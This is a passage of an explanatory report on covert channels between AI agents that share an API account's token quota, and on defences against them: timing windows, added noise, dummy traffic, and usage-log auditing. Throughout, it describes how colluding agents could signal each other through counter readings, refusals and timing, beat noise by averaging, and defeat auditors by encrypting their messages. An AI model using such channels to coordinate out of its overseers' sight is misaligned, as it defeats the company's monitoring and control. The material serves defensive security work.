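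| 10 seconds | 360 bits | 20 to 30 seconds |
| 1 minute | 60 bits | 2 to 3 minutes |
| 10 minutes | 6 bits | 20 to 30 minutes |

A visitor to the website won't wait two minutes for an answer, but an agent that prepares reports overnight can. *Covert Bits Through Queues* (2016) cites theoretical work on the same trade-off, which models the defender as a jammer who disrupts the covert parties' timing but can delay traffic only for a limited time.

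To keep to the one-bit bound, a gateway that uses windows also has to release all of the website agent's answers for a window together or hold them all back. Suppose the agent submits seven requests in a window and the gateway instead admits as many as the pool allows. The number admitted can be anything from zero to seven, which can convey up to three bits.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) finds the same problem on a much larger scale, in a design for monitoring the traffic of an AI computing cluster. A ten-millisecond window on a very fast link can contain up to 625,000 small packets, so the packet count alone can carry about 19 bits. The order of packets from different connections can carry even more. The paper proposes fixing the order and the number of packets per connection in each window, which leaves mainly the opening and closing of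 connections as a signal.

If a gateway similarly fixes how many tokens each agent may use per window, and the pool can always supply them, it has given each agent a reservation. This splits the quota, with the waste that involves. Windows are therefore most useful when the company can accept a small leak to keep a shared pool.

### Deliberate noise

Noise makes each observation less reliable without necessarily delaying it. Hu developed one form, *fuzzy time*, for a secure version of the VAX computer that ran several virtual machines. Fuzzy time adds small random errors to every clock a program can read, so the program can't measure short delays accurately. According to Gligor, it slowed a VAX system by only 5% to 6%.

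Fuzzy time did not eliminate the leak, though. Trostle (1993), in *Modelling a Fuzzy Time System*, analysed a model in which the clock ticked every 20 milliseconds on average, as on the VAX, and found a remaining channel of roughly 50 bits per second. That is about one bit per tick, and 50 times the rate that the American criteria considered acceptable in most settings. Trostle suggested further changes, including a redesigned scheduler.

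Fuzzy time would help even less on an API account. The effect of using 250,000 tokens lasts 30 seconds, so a clock would have to be wrong by many seconds to hide it. An agent that browses the web or exchanges messages with customers could also get the time elsewhere.

Replacing a number with a random one works better when the original has no meaning. In Gligor's example, an operating system numbers its processes in sequence, which lets one program detect whether another has started a process. Such a channel can carry 10 to 500 bits per second, but assigning the numbers at random can make it negligible with almost no loss of performance. A gateway that numbers its requests in sequence has the same flaw and the same fix. But if a gateway reports a remaining allowance, any noise that hides other agents' use also makes the figure less useful.

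The company could instead add noise to the pool itself. Other programs' activity can cut a typical channel's bandwidth by up to about 75%, so Gligor suggests running spurious processes to add noise, although they also slow the system down. *TurboCC* (2020) describes a similar trade-off for a covert channel that uses a processor's clock frequency. Artificial load considerably reduced the channel's throughput, but could also greatly reduce performance.

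The cost of adding noise to an API account's use can be estimated with the formula for Gaussian noise. In the earlier example, two agents could send 33 bits an hour through the counter readings of a busy Claude Fable 5.2 account. Cutting this rate by 75% requires about four times as much variance in the other agents' use. Dummy requests of 100,000 tokens each, sent at random times and averaging about 141,000 tokens per minute, would provide that variance. They would use 28% of the Start tier's limit and cost about $68 an hour. The gateway could save the money by setting the tokens aside at random instead of using them, but the honest agents would still lose that share of the quota.

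Even then, a receiver can recover much of the signal by averaging. If the noise is independent from one reading to the next, averaging *n* readings divides its standard deviation by √*n*, while the signal stays the same. If the noise doubles, the receiver therefore needs four times as many readings. The same rule applies to attacks on encryption devices. The patent *Differential power analysis method and apparatus* estimates that if the signal were 300 times weaker relative to the noise, an attacker would need roughly 90,000 times as many observations, but that this would generally not prevent the attack.

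On the busy Claude account, the website agent needed 40 readings, or under seven minutes, to learn the answer to a yes-or-no question with 99% accuracy. With twice as much noise it would need 160 readings, or 27 minutes, and with ten times as much, 4,000 readings, or about 11 hours. That much noise could protect a password that changes every hour, but not a merger that has to stay secret for a month.

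If the gateway adds noise only to the figures it reports, it can choose one random error per minute and use it in every response that minute. Extra readings within the minute then don't help the receiver, although readings from different minutes still do. If the noise has a known range, a sender can also overcome it by making a larger change, as with Linux's randomized limit. Wu and Ford object that early proposals to add random noise gave no formal bound on the leak, whereas a fixed window does.

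### What usage logs can establish

The company can also leave the channel open and record how the agents use the pool. Gligor calls this deterrence, and it works only if auditors can reliably detect the channel's use and identify both the sender and the receiver.

If each agent has its own API key, a log organized by key shows how many tokens each agent spent and when. The company also has to be able to match one agent's records with another's. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes tracing harmful results to a particular agent or decision as intractable unless a central gateway attaches a common identifier to related requests.

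As well as usage, the gateway should record the account's remaining allowance at each request, along with the headers, error and delay that the agent received. An auditor can then tell what each agent could have learned. Gligor noted that the audit records of the time contained the program, the type of event and whether it succeeded, but not the shared variable that carried the signal. For an API account, that variable is the remaining allowance.

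It is harder to tell which agent was sending and which was receiving, because the same request can do both. Gligor found that errors are more informative than successes here, since a program that gets an exhaustion error has certainly observed the state of the resource. A refusal in the log therefore identifies a possible receiver, but it doesn't show that the agent paid attention to it. An agent that reads a counter in an ordinary response leaves no sign of it.

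An auditor usually can't recover the message either. Gligor points out that the sender can encrypt it first, and that the records don't distinguish real information from noise. An auditor can confidently classify only constant streams of zeros or ones as noise.

False alarms can make it impossible to distinguish covert use from innocent activity. Honest agents produce bursts whenever they start a long document, and their requests often collide. *HiveMind* reports an incident in which 11 coding agents shared one Anthropic key and three of them failed, wasting about 135,000 tokens. It attributes this to poor coordination and estimates that starting the agents five seconds apart would have prevented the failures. To an auditor with only the usage log, such an incident could look like deliberate interference.

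Even a fairly accurate detector would produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a company runs 50 agents around the clock and a detector wrongly flags 1% of the hours in which an agent is behaving normally. That is about 360 false alarms a month. If agents used the channel in ten of that month's hours and the detector caught all ten, about 97% of its alarms would still be false. *AgenticOS* proposes comparing each agent's call frequency and output size with its usual behaviour, and blocking or restricting the agent when they differ. This approach would have the same problem, and automatic blocking would interrupt an agent's work with each false alarm.

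Gligor considers a noisy channel harder to audit correctly than a noiseless one, and suggests that this could make some noisy channels more attractive to use. A company that adds random traffic to its pool may therefore slow the channel but make its use harder to detect.

Auditors can do better by calculating the most that could have leaked than by trying to prove that something did. Suppose the gateway hides the counters and suspends the website agent for review after 12 refusals in 500 requests. This limits the number of possible patterns of admissions and refusals, so the pattern can convey at most 79 bits. If each response also included a rounded token counter, the limit would be almost 4,500 bits. The 79-bit limit excludes anything the agent learns from delays, but the company can calculate it without deciding which bursts were suspicious.

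If the logs suggest a link between two agents, the company can test it. The gateway can shift the contract agent's requests by random amounts and check whether the website agent's behaviour shifts too. A consistent response would show that one agent's use affects the other. A correlation in the logs can't show this, because both agents may simply be busier during office hours. The test wouldn't show that either agent intended to communicate.

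The bill also provides some evidence, particularly once the gateway has hidden the counters, because a sender then has to cause refusals or delays. Using up a full Claude Fable 5.2 bucket in the Start tier costs $4. If sending a 64-bit key required 32 refusals, each after using up a full bucket, it would add about $128 to the bill, and other agents would get refusals too. This would be hard to explain if the sender normally summarizes a few contracts a day.

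The cost is a less reliable warning on a busy account, because honest agents have already used most of the allowance and a small extra amount can cause a refusal. The cost is also much lower for cheaper models. A full bucket of two million tokens for Claude Haiku 5.5 costs 20 cents, so the same 32 refusals would cost $6.40. An alert based on each agent's share of the limit would catch this more easily than one based on dollars. Neither alert would catch a contract agent that signals only through the timing of its normal work.
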